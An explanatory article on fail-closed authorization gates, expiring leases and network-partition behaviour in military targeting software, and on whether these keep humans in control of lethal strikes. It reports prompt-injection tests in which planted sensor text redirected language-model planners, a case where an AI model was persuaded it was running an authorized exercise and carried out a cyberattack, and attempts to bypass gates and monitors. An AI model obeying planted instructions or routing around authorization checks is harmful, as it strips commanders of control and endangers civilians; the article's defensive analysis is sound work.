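# Fail-closed authorization and partition-tolerant design in military targeting software, and whether they keep humans in control

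## What is targeting software, and where can a human decision enter it?

Armed forces use targeting software to find possible targets, rank them, match them with weapons and pass on orders to attack. Some of these programs advise human staff, while others run inside weapons that can select and strike a target without human intervention. As both kinds have become faster, engineers and lawyers have proposed ways to build human permission into the software. A system can be designed to attack only with a valid authorization from a named person, to follow a fixed rule when its communications fail, and to slow the stream of proposed targets so that reviewers can keep up. Whether these measures keep people in control of lethal force depends first on where in the process a person makes a decision.

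### From sensor to strike

US forces call the sequence of steps in an attack the "kill chain". The joint version is find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, while the Army uses its own cycle of decide, detect, deliver and assess. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* discusses the difference. In the Army's cycle, a human decision comes before any sensor detects anything, because the commander first decides which kinds of target matter. Dividing the sequence into eight steps makes it easier to see who does what. Suppose the target is a truck-mounted missile launcher.

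In the detection step, a drone films a truck and vision software draws a labelled box around it. Software helps most here, because sensors collect far more than people can look at. In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026), Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his analysts often left much of their information unexamined. The next step is identification, which means establishing whether the truck is a launcher or a fuel tanker, whose it is, and whether anyone may lawfully attack it. Software can offer a category and a confidence score, but the law of war also requires that the object contribute effectively to military action and that destroying it offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm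 peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats these as value judgements that technical indicators cannot settle, though it records that some experts expect better technology to overcome the difficulty.

Tracking means following the truck from one camera to the next. Software can do nearly all of it, but a person may have to judge whether the truck that leaves a tunnel is the one that went in. Nomination puts the truck on a list of proposed targets. In March 2026 a US defence official said that generative AI might rank such lists and recommend what to strike first, with humans vetting the result (Genetic Literacy Project, *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions*, 2026). The next step is choosing a weapon. A program can compare the weapons in range and estimate the blast, but a person has to judge whether the expected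 harm to civilians would be excessive.

Authorization is the step at which a person with the necessary authority approves the attack. Firing may follow immediately or hours later. An operator may fire the weapon or software may choose the moment, and some weapons accept no further commands after launch. The last step is assessment, when software compares images from before and after the strike and a person decides whether to strike again. A mistake in assessment can put a truck back on the target list even though it was already destroyed or was the wrong truck.

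A human decision can enter at any of the eight steps. ABC 17 News reports that US law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions". That would be true whether an officer examined the evidence at every step or approved at the sixth and accepted the software's answers to the first five.

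### Software that advises and weapons that select

The best-known advisory system is the Maven Smart System, which is made by the data company Palantir and widely used. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage. According to Lawfare, special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, and even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps later developed the present system with technology companies over a series of exercises.

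Maven now gives commanders a digital map that combines many kinds of sensor data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the AI flags objects of interest and analysts review and validate its labels. A TechYes article on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting adds that Maven pairs targets with weapons and lets users click quickly through the remaining steps. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). According to CSET, the 18th Airborne Corps did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. This comparison measures staffing, not accuracy, and fewer people in the process means fewer in a position to object.

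A weapon that selects its own targets needs no such staff at the moment of attack. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. When there are too many threats for a person to follow, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, and it engages them by itself (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons in 2023.

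That policy, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is "operator-supervised" if the operator can still step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify targets, rank them and time the shot.

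So the whole distinction depends on selection, and people disagree about what counts as selecting a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a hard case. Aerial reconnaissance spots a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific group, and 20 minutes later a commander sends a drone swarm against it, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, has the commander selected those targets, or have the drones?

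The same hardware can also be either autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as needing only a supervisor, and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each engagement. Operating procedure, and perhaps a software setting, makes the Altius semi-autonomous, so nobody could classify it by inspecting the airframe.

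CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes counting as an autonomous weapon any agent able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands munitions from a headquarters. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, according to Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. By that description, Maven falls outside even this wider definition because people still approve the strikes. But a change of permissions could bring it within the definition without creating a new weapon for anyone to review, which is a good reason to take the CSIS proposal seriously.

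### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument describes human control in terms of a loop. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the individual attack or can stop it.

The first two positions differ in what the system does when the human doesn't respond. A *consent* system waits for a human to approve an action, while a *veto* system acts unless a human objects in time. Both may show an officer the same screen, but if the officer is distracted or the radio link fails, the consent system does nothing and the veto system fires.

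The US military appears to be preparing for humans to initiate fewer actions and supervise more of them. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, which it has not published. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes wording reported by Bloomberg, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and takes it to mean that commanders will monitor strikes that AI initiates. The phrase does not establish this, because an "action" might be sending a drone back for a second look. Amoussou writes that AI can initiate only certain steps of the process and that commanders still decide whether to use force.

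Horowitz would drop the word "loop" because, he argues, it suggests continuous oversight of each shot, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have once they leave the aircraft. He has a point about missiles, but the loop terms remain useful for software that waits for a person's answer, because a line of code determines whether it needs consent to proceed or proceeds unless vetoed.

### Two standards for the human part

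The American standard requires *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force, but not a human decision for each attack. In one of Horowitz's examples, a missile that searches for its own target after launch and cannot be recalled still meets the standard, because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator launched the missile. The United States has deliberately left "appropriate" undefined, on the ground that the right level varies with the setting.

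Many states and campaign groups prefer the term *meaningful human control*. They usually mean that an informed person must be able to decide on an attack and to intervene in it. They worry that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, as Boulanin and colleagues put it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should accept meaningful human control as a standard. The US government has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision weapons would not meet.

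Neither standard has an agreed definition. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* finds that supporters of human intervention differ on what it should involve, from the ability to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control "at all times". In April 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines terms from both sides without resolving their disagreement.

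### Locks, cash machines and restaurant tables

The designs that would ensure a human decision use ideas from ordinary engineering. A system is *fail-closed* if it refuses to act when an authorization is missing, expired or unverifiable, or when the checker has a fault. For example, a fail-closed card terminal in a shop declines every payment when it cannot reach the bank. A *fail-open* system goes ahead when it cannot make the check or when nobody objects, like a car-park barrier that lifts when the ticket machine breaks.

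Whether a system should allow or refuse an action when something fails depends on whom that default protects. When a hospital with electric locks loses power, the fire exit should unlock so people can get out, but the drug storeroom should stay locked. The same applies to weapons. Refusing to fire on a truck that has stopped near homes protects the families who live there, but refusing to fire on an incoming missile endangers a ship's crew.

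In a fail-closed targeting system, every weapon command would have to pass an *authorization gate*, a component outside the targeting model that can block the command. The gate would check for an *authorization token*, a signed record of what a named human has permitted, against which targets, where and until when. Permission that expires unless somebody renews it is called a *lease*. Public documents describe such gates mostly as proposals and give little information about what fielded weapons contain.

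A *network partition* is a break in communications that leaves parts of a system running but unable to reach each other. For example, the line between two cash machines that serve one joint account might go down. Each machine can then pay out and risk an overdraft, or refuse and risk turning away a customer who has enough money. A *partition-tolerant* system keeps operating during the break in a way its designers defined beforehand, such as by allowing only small withdrawals.

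*Flow control* limits how fast one part of a system may send work to another. A restaurant does this when it seats a new party every few minutes so that the kitchen doesn't get forty orders at once. In targeting software, flow control limits how fast proposed strikes reach the people who review them. Overloading these reviewers matters because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, as when drivers follow a satnav down a closed road.

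### Three clocks

All of these designs must account for differences between the time the machine needs, the time a person needs and the time available to engage the target.

Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said in March 2026, in a statement that CSET quotes, that AI tools turn work that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a product intended to do this. A system works at *machine speed* when it can finish an action before a human could examine it.

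The time available to act on a target ranges from days to about a minute. Planners of daily air sorties have worked for decades to a 72-hour timeline, and a bridge will still be there at the end of it. In Just Security's example, the sighting of the tanks was 20 minutes old when the drones set off, and the formation had broken up before they arrived. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 67 seconds after the ship detects it 20 kilometres away.

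The time a person needs to check a target hardly changes. To find out whether the label on the truck is right, someone must look at the pictures, ask how old they are and find out who lives nearby. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* cites CSET for Maven's stated goal in 2024, which was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person handling them in turn would have 3.6 seconds for each, and twenty people sharing them equally would have 72 seconds for each, though not all of those decisions need be strikes. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it.

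Nobody can carefully review each shot against the missile, so a human decision has to come earlier, when someone switches the gun to automatic and accepts the limits within which it will fire. There are days to review the bridge, so if a reviewer gets only seconds, the pace comes from the software and the commanders who chose to run it that fast.

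## How does fail-closed authorization work?

A fail-closed weapon fires only if it has a valid permission. An officer's decision must therefore be in a form that a machine can check, and the authorization gate must compare every weapon command with that decision.

If a major decides that one particular drone may strike the truck with the missile launcher, within a marked area and before 14:30, that decision goes into an authorization token. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes such a token in detail, but for robots that take their plans from a language model, and its main example is a hospital delivery. The token identifies the mission, the robot and the issuer. It lists the permitted actions, objects and regions, sets numerical limits such as a top speed, and specifies conditions that must hold at the time. It also includes an expiry time, a one-time number that prevents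 reuse, and a rule for how many people must approve. A weapon token would need much the same fields.

The major then signs the token with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved this exact text and that nobody has altered it since. Software may help draft the token from a typed order, but in AuthGuard-R a person must confirm the structured version before signing, because the gate reads only that version. The typed order stays on file to explain the order to people. These steps don't ensure that the order is a good one, so if the major marks the wrong area, the gate will still enforce it.

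### From proposal to decision

The targeting model proposes a command: strike object 17, at these coordinates, with this munition. Models phrase such proposals in different ways, so a translator first puts the command into a fixed format. Chepuri and Srivastava do not let this translator guess. If it meets an object it does not recognise, it must reject the command or ask for clarification, and it may not substitute the nearest thing on the list. The command then reaches the gate. Adapted to a weapon, the gate's logic fits in a few lines:

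```
function valid(command, token):
    return signature_is_genuine(token)
       and signer_may_order(token.signer, command)
       and token.weapon == this_weapon
       and not (expired(token) or revoked(token) or used(token))
       and command.target in token.targets
       and command.location in token.area
       and sensor_evidence_is_fresh_and_matches(command, token)

function decide(command, token):
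    try:
        if not valid(command, token):            return REFUSE
        if needs_another_approval(command):
            if ask_human(command) is not YES:    return REFUSE
            if not valid(command, token):        return REFUSE
        write_to_log(command, token, PERMIT)
        return PERMIT
    on any error or timeout:
        return REFUSE
```

Only one line returns PERMIT. The word "and" joins all the conditions, so a genuine signature cannot make up for a wrong location. The code writes the log entry before it returns PERMIT, so if the disk is full and the write fails, it refuses. A complete version would also log each refusal and its reason.

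This code cannot handle one failure, that of the processor it runs on. If the processor fails, the gate sends no signal, so the weapon must require a PERMIT signal before it fires. If the weapon fired unless it received a REFUSE signal, the system would be fail-open however careful the code was.

The gate can also refer a decision to a human. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that can permit, defer or deny actions by software agents that issue refunds or change cloud servers. Deferring suspends the action until a person approves or rejects it, or time runs out. A crash or timeout in the gate itself counts as a denial. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which proposes rules for AI agents in high-risk work, would let a system treat human review as an option only while a qualified reviewer can finish before the deadline. If the only qualified officer is busy for the next ten minutes and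 the launcher will leave in five, the review can't finish in time, and a fail-closed system should refuse.

Afterwards, investigators need to know what the gate decided and on what information. In AuthGuard-R, each log entry includes a *hash* of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Altering an old entry therefore invalidates every later one. Someone could still replace the whole log, so AuthGuard-R regularly signs the latest hash or deposits it with a separate service.

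The checks take very little time, so almost all the delay in a fail-closed system comes from waiting for people. On an ordinary desktop machine, Faramesh needed about 2 milliseconds for a typical decision and under 10 milliseconds for 95% of them.

### Why the gate sits outside the model

A language model receives orders and observations as one stream, so anyone who controls some of the observations can insert a false order among them. Training the targeting model to follow orders would be simpler than fail-closed authorization, but it has this weakness.

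Burak Oktenli, who researches authority over autonomous systems and develops products for it, gives a recent example in a June 2026 article for Modern War Institute. State-linked attackers persuaded an AI model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of a cyberattack on about thirty organizations. Oktenli concludes that a safeguard inside the model has the same blind spots as the model, and that the binding check should be outside it, where persuasion can't change the result.

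Chepuri and Srivastava tested this on a small scale. In their hospital example, a robot carrying medicine to Station 101 encounters a printed notice that redirects all packages to Station 103. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anything, so a conventional safety check would allow the trip. They wrote 11 commands of this kind, all physically safe but unauthorized. The safety check allowed all 11. Adding the authorization gate blocked all 11 and still let seven legitimate commands through. Similarly, a check that keeps a drone clear of friendly aircraft would not stop the drone from attacking a different truck from the one authorized.

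They then gave two language models tasks to plan, together with planted text that supposedly came from cameras, audio or printed notes. Only the gate received the signed mission for each task. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 of the resulting commands, but this was easy because it only had to detect that a field in the command differed from the same field in the token. No robot moved, and both planners were small models. The difference between the planners is more informative, because it suggests that an army that relied on the model to ignore planted instructions would get a different level of protection whenever it changed models.

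### Why it must be the only route to the weapon

An external gate cannot stop commands that reach the weapon by another route, such as a maintenance port or an old control program that nobody removed. The most tempting bypass is a fallback that lets commands through when the gate fails. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a robot's controller must not carry out the model's raw command just because the authorization software has crashed.

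*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical proof that no command can bypass the gate it designs for robots, assuming the machinery accepts commands only from that gate. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, and the hard part is building a machine that satisfies it.

In Faramesh, the component that carries out an action accepts it only with a signed permit for that exact action. Fatmi tried to get around this by calling the component directly, using different software and reusing old permits, and reports no success in 10,000 attempts at each. But he also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, and by his definition the missing 0.07% consists of actions that ran without a valid permit. He attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose. Seven such actions in 10,000 might be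 acceptable for refunds, but an engineer would have to trace every one if the software controlled a weapon.

Faramesh also has a "shadow mode", in which the gate records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. This is a reasonable way to test new rules before enforcing them, but it means that a gate and a complete log are not enough to show an inspector that the gate could stop anything.

### What hardware adds

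Whoever controls a computer can rewrite the software on it. In Faramesh's simplest arrangement, the gate runs inside the agent's own program, and Fatmi acknowledges that this assumes nobody has compromised the machine. Oktenli would anchor the check in hardware that the AI system does not control. Such a device could hold the keys and sit in the firing circuit, so that the weapon would be electrically unable to fire without the device's signal.

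Hardware can also protect the gate's memory. AuthGuard-R keeps a register of used tokens to prevent reuse. If someone restores yesterday's backup of the register, a token used this morning looks unused again, and a signature check won't catch it because the signature is genuine. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest, as one remedy, a counter that can only go up, so that the gate can detect an old copy.

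Similar locks have existed for more than sixty years. In the early 1960s, the United States was placing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped the shipments until there were plans to fit the weapons with *permissive action links*, which keep a nuclear weapon inoperable until it receives a code. According to the National Security Archive, the policy reflected fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one.

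In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. An attached memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explains that bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The programme had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close to the front. In August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on Minuteman missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report.

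Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, in order of difficulty: stopping a lone psychotic, meeting the legal requirements of American control, preventing soldiers from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or in combat, and making a stolen weapon useless. The available locks could not fully achieve the last aim, because thieves would have time to bypass them. Wiesner recommended research into weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried to bypass the locks. According to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, later locks encrypt the settings a warhead needs to detonate properly, and some wreck the weapon without a nuclear explosion if someone defeats its other protections.

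Wiesner also pointed out that commanders could keep the number at any level. If circumstances demanded, they could give it to the American custodian in the field, which would return the weapon to the readiness and control it had before the lock. The lock guaranteed only that somebody had supplied the number, and that could be the president or a junior officer next to the bomb, depending on where commanders kept it. A targeting gate would work the same way, because it enforces whatever list of authorized signers its owners give it.

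### A proposal for weapons

Oktenli's June 2026 article applies these ideas to autonomous weapons in general. He argues that if a weapon acts by default under human supervision and finishes an action before the human can intervene, then in practice it acted without authority, even though the commander is responsible for the result. He proposes three design properties.

His first proposal is the external gate, preferably anchored in hardware. He also wants the system to pause for a limited time before any high-stakes action, and to abort if it has not received authority by then. Finally, he would set the amount of autonomy by what the action might harm. A drone could move or collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need human approval. The system would also hand the decision to a human when its confidence in its sensor data fell, or when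 its proposed action did not match its own assessment. The operator would see only four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort.

Oktenli offers a way to choose which actions to slow down. He says his answer is not to slow autonomy to human speed, because an enemy would not do the same, but a strike that waits for a person does proceed at human speed. Much therefore depends on how the system recognises the actions that matter. Software has to determine that a target is near a hospital before the rule about hospitals can apply.

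He also warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and that a gate that checks them one at a time will miss it. His proposal only partly solves this problem. It requires a human to approve the strike, which is the last step, but earlier steps may already have determined which truck the officer sees and which evidence comes with it. In an August 2026 follow-up for Modern War Institute, he adds that a system that withdraws permission also needs a rule for restoring it.

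Oktenli has a stake in whether the Pentagon requires authorization gates, because he would be well placed to supply them. His *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an abstract for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, lists four provisional patents and a set of simulations under the name AUTHREX. Oktenli (2026) published a design for a drone with built-in control of its authority, along with data from 250 simulated runs. *BLADE-CUAS Governance Node* applies the AUTHREX process to defence against drones, with pauses for deliberation that vary in length with the level of authority. It is also a reference design that its developers have validated in simulation. Oktenli's argument about a supervisor who cannot keep up should still be judged on its merits, but nothing he has published shows one of these designs working in a fielded weapon.

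The software designs have commercial connections as well. Fatmi works for Faramesh Labs, which is named after the system he tested.

### Between the check and the shot

Suppose the major approves the strike at 14:05 based on an image from 14:02, and the drone is in position at 14:20. The token is still genuine and valid for another ten minutes, but by then a family may have stopped beside the truck. The launcher may have driven off and a fuel tanker taken its place. Or an engineer may have installed a new version of the vision model that would no longer label the truck a launcher.

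Security engineers call this the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*. A shorter expiry time narrows the gap but does not close it, because a family can arrive at the target within a minute.

A better method is to tie the permission to the evidence behind it. The token can include fingerprints of the image the major saw, the version of the model that labelled it and the rules of engagement then in force. Just before the weapon fires, the gate compares these with current fingerprints and blocks the shot if they differ. Faramesh does this for software, with permits that contain the policy version and fingerprints of the action and the system's state. Fatmi submitted 50,000 actions under an outdated policy version, and Faramesh rejected all of them.

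When a person approves an action, Faramesh treats the approval as one more fact about the current situation, and the gate runs all its checks again before the action can go ahead. That is why the pseudocode calls `valid` a second time. If the officer takes four minutes to answer, the gate checks the conditions at the end of those four minutes. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) goes further, with a design for autonomous software agents in which no permission carries over from an earlier decision. The system has to construct its authority from current conditions at the moment of action, and it halts if it cannot.

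This is harder on a battlefield than in an office, because a policy document's fingerprint stays the same until someone edits the document, while no two frames from a drone's camera are identical. If the gate required an exact match with the image the major saw, it would block every shot. The designers therefore have to choose which facts to check and how much each may vary. They might require that the truck is within 50 metres of its earlier position, that the model still labels it a launcher and that nobody has appeared within the expected blast area. If the limits are too tight, a passing cloud can cancel a lawful strike, but if they are too loose, the gate will accept a scene that the major never approved.

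Part of the gap remains whatever they choose. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 20 seconds to reach a truck six kilometres away. The gate can make its last check at launch. If the family arrives after that, the strike can be stopped only if the missile still accepts commands.

### A gate cannot tell whether its inputs are true

All of these checks compare one record with another. The gate can check that the reported position lies inside the permitted area, but it cannot independently verify the report. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot whose navigation system places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103. Even a gate that works correctly would then approve an action in the wrong room.

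*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), by Or, chief executive of the company STATE16, calls such a case a silent failure, because the system keeps running, shows high confidence and raises no alarm. The paper gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 metres a second and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. Part of the aisle is hidden from its sensors, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor and ought to stop or slow down. But its map is out of date and shows the aisle as open. The instruction to move to a certain pallet is harmless, so it passes a check on the instruction. The motor controller also accepts the movement, because the speed is within limits according to the map.

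Or's remedy is to also check whether the evidence is good enough to act on, using the age of the map and the health of the sensors. This would catch many ordinary faults but would not reliably detect deception that gives the sensors fresh, consistent readings, such as a decoy truck with the right shape and heat.

People can also leave a condition out of the rules. During the AuthGuard-R tests, the gate allowed a robot's request to return to base. The researchers had meant to permit this only when the battery was low, but had not written that into the policy. Once they did, the gate rejected the same request. They found the omission because they were examining a small number of results closely and knew what they had intended.

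Qin and colleagues tested a gate in 1,000 randomized simulations of a robot arm on a mobile base. In about half of them, the robot attempted something unauthorized, such as handling a restricted object. In the others, something went wrong after a permitted action had begun, such as the arm using too much force or a person coming too close. The gate stopped 96.2% of the unauthorized actions and refused no legitimate ones. A separate monitor, which watched actions in progress, missed 38.7% of the later violations. It detected people coming too close only 24.8% of the time.

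The 38.7% miss rate comes mainly from detection probabilities the researchers chose, not from the quality of any real sensor. They gave the monitor a fixed chance of detecting a violation in each of four simulated settings, ranging from 30% to 90% and averaging 60%, and it detected 61.3% of violations. When they raised the chance to 100% in every setting, it detected 96.4%. The trials also did not test human judgement, because a random number generator supplied the human approvals.

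The researchers also built comparison systems that checked commands only before an action began, and these detected none of the violations that arose later. An authorization gate that stopped checking once it had approved a launch would have the same weakness. The monitor did poorly when people came too close because its designers had configured it to respond to people only in the setting meant for spaces shared with humans, so it ignored them in every other setting. A targeting token would have the same flaw if it set detailed conditions for the launcher but none for the houses beside it.

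### What is known about fielded weapons

Permissive action links show that a government can build a fail-closed lock into a weapon and keep it there for decades. But they are much simpler than the gates in the 2026 designs. The 1962 locks checked a number and had no information about the target, the area or the time.

Far less is public about conventional weapons. US policy requires designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgment but, as Oktenli points out in his article for Modern War Institute, it does not supply a mechanism. In the DARPA abstract, he also claims that no fielded system governs autonomous authority "proportionally", meaning in proportion to how far the system can trust its sensors. His own designs would fill that gap. The claim does not rule out fail-closed authorization in existing weapons, since a weapon could lack proportional control and still be unable to fire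 without a valid code.

Some conventional weapons may already contain such gates without the public knowing, since armed forces have good reasons to keep their firing logic secret. Public statements rarely show whether a weapon has one. Anduril's rule that an operator decides on each Altius engagement could be implemented as a lock in the firing circuit, a setting in the software or a sentence in the operating manual. An operator who follows the rules would notice no difference, but an operator could ignore the manual, and a technician could change the setting.

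## What happens to an authorization when the network splits?

Most of the gate's checks need only the token and the weapon's own sensors and clock. But the gate must also check that nobody has revoked the token or already used it, and that information may be stored elsewhere. Suppose that at 14:08 the major sees a family stop beside the truck with the missile launcher and withdraws permission for the strike. If a hill, a broken antenna or enemy jamming has already cut off the drone, its gate will still have a genuine, unexpired token.

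### The CAP theorem

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch at MIT proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and engineers now call the result the CAP theorem. *Consistency* means the system behaves as if one machine held the only copy of the data and handled requests one at a time, so anyone who reads a value after a change has gone through gets the new value. *Availability* means every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. *Partition tolerance* means both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

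In the proof, a broken network separates headquarters from the drone, and the shared value is set to "permitted". Headquarters changes the value to "withdrawn". Because the system is available, this change goes through without any reply from the drone. When the drone's gate then looks up the value, the drone's side of the system must also respond. It has received no messages since the break, just as if headquarters had changed nothing. It must therefore answer "permitted" in both cases, and that answer is out of date if headquarters has withdrawn permission.

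A system can avoid giving an outdated answer only by giving up availability. Gilbert and Lynch point out that a system that ignores every request is consistent and tolerates any partition. The equivalent here is a weapon that never fires. Their more useful version keeps the value on one designated machine, which the others query each time. A weapon designed this way would query headquarters before every shot and fire only if it received an answer.

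Refusing can also be a mistake. If the major never withdrew permission, a drone that refuses lets the launcher escape. A gate that is cut off may allow a strike without permission or refuse one that is still permitted, and it can rule out only one of these mistakes. A fail-closed gate rules out strikes without permission. A bank can accept the equivalent mistake at its cash machines because it can recover an overdraft later, but a strike can't be undone.

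Without a clock, a machine cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch show that a machine with a clock can wait for a round trip plus the processing time and, if no reply has come, conclude that something is lost, provided there is a known limit on how long messages and processing take. If a message takes at most two seconds and headquarters needs at most one second to process it, the wait is five seconds. They also prove that the theorem still holds for machines with clocks, but a clock does let the drone detect that it is cut off and switch to a rule that its designers wrote for that situation. Military radio has no firm limit on delay, so the designers have to pick one, and if they pick a short one, the drone will treat a slow link as a broken one.

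### Old tracks and old permissions

Armed forces share a lot of information that can safely be a little out of date, most of it *tracks*, or running records of where an object is and what it seems to be. Anduril's Lattice software connects sensors, vehicles and operators through a network of computers, each with its own copy of the tracks. According to an older edition of Anduril's *Entities overview*, this shared picture "eventually becomes consistent between nodes", meaning that the copies may differ for a while but converge as messages get through.

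This works because an old track is still useful and easy to replace. A minute-old sighting of a truck shows the staff which road it was on, and a newer sighting can replace it when the link returns. The current edition of Anduril's *Entities overview* says that incomplete records are also valuable and that developers' code must handle them. Most records also need an expiry time. In one example, an aircraft's track expires five minutes after it is created, so a computer that receives no further updates eventually removes the aircraft from the map.

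Whether old data is tolerable depends on how it is used. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling (2023) distinguishes command of a force from control of its "effects", such as artillery fire. Commanders can work with late information as long as the picture is as complete as staff can reasonably make it, but control of effects needs the shortest possible delay.

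Lattice lets an operator override part of a track, for instance by marking a vehicle as hostile, and the change then spreads to the other computers. Suppose an operator changes "hostile" to "neutral" during a break in communications. Computers cut off from that operator will still show the vehicle as hostile. An officer using that track to plan tomorrow's patrols loses little, but an officer using it to order a strike could kill the people in the vehicle. Both the permission to strike and the facts that justify it must therefore be current.

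### Permission that expires by itself

Headquarters can give the drone a permission that expires after a set time, so the permission ends even if headquarters cannot reach the drone to withdraw it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced this idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. When a workstation receives a file, the file server blocks changes to it for, say, ten seconds unless the workstation approves them. If the workstation does not respond to a request for approval, the server waits until the ten seconds are over before allowing the change. The workstation must then check with the server before using its copy again, so it will not use an outdated copy even if the two machines cannot communicate.

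In a weapon system, headquarters takes the place of the file server. Suppose headquarters gives a drone a 30-second lease and renews it every few seconds, and their clocks may differ by up to one second. The drone may fire until its own clock reaches the expiry time.

| Time at headquarters | What happens | What the major can be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:50 | Headquarters renews the lease until 14:08:20 | The drone may fire |
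| 14:07:53 | The link fails | The drone may still fire |
| 14:08:00 | The major withdraws permission, but the message does not arrive | Nothing has changed for the drone |
| 14:08:20 | The lease expires by the headquarters clock | A drone whose clock is one second slow reads 14:08:19 and may still fire |
| 14:08:21 | The drone's clock has reached 14:08:20 at the latest | The drone can no longer launch |
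| 14:08:41 | Twenty seconds have passed since the last possible launch | No missile is still in the air |

The major therefore has to wait 21 seconds before she can be sure that the permission has expired. If she had withdrawn it immediately after a renewal, she would have had to wait 31 seconds. She doesn't need a reply from the drone, but headquarters must stop renewing the lease and must know when it last renewed it.

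In Gray and Cheriton's design, the lease holder applies the safety margin instead, by subtracting the possible clock error and the time the lease took to arrive. The drone would then stop at 29 seconds or earlier by its own clock, and headquarters could rely on it having stopped by 30. The designers should also allow for the firing delay. If a missile leaves its rail two seconds after the gate returns PERMIT, the gate has to stop returning PERMIT two seconds before the lease ends.

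The last row of the table allows for the missile's 20-second flight because a lease has no effect on a missile after launch. Even a missile that accepts new commands in flight needs a working link to receive them, and an ordinary shell has no receiver. If the drone is the munition, its gate can keep checking the lease until the drone can no longer turn away, which may be several minutes after take-off. This is one advantage of an explosive drone over a shell.

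### When the clock is wrong

Leases rely on clocks, and Gray and Cheriton explain that two clock errors are dangerous: a slow clock lets the holder keep using a lease that has ended, and a fast clock makes the issuer conclude too early that the lease is over. In the example, either error could lead the major to tell an ambulance that the road is safe while the drone can still fire. The opposite errors only make the drone stop too soon or headquarters wait too long.

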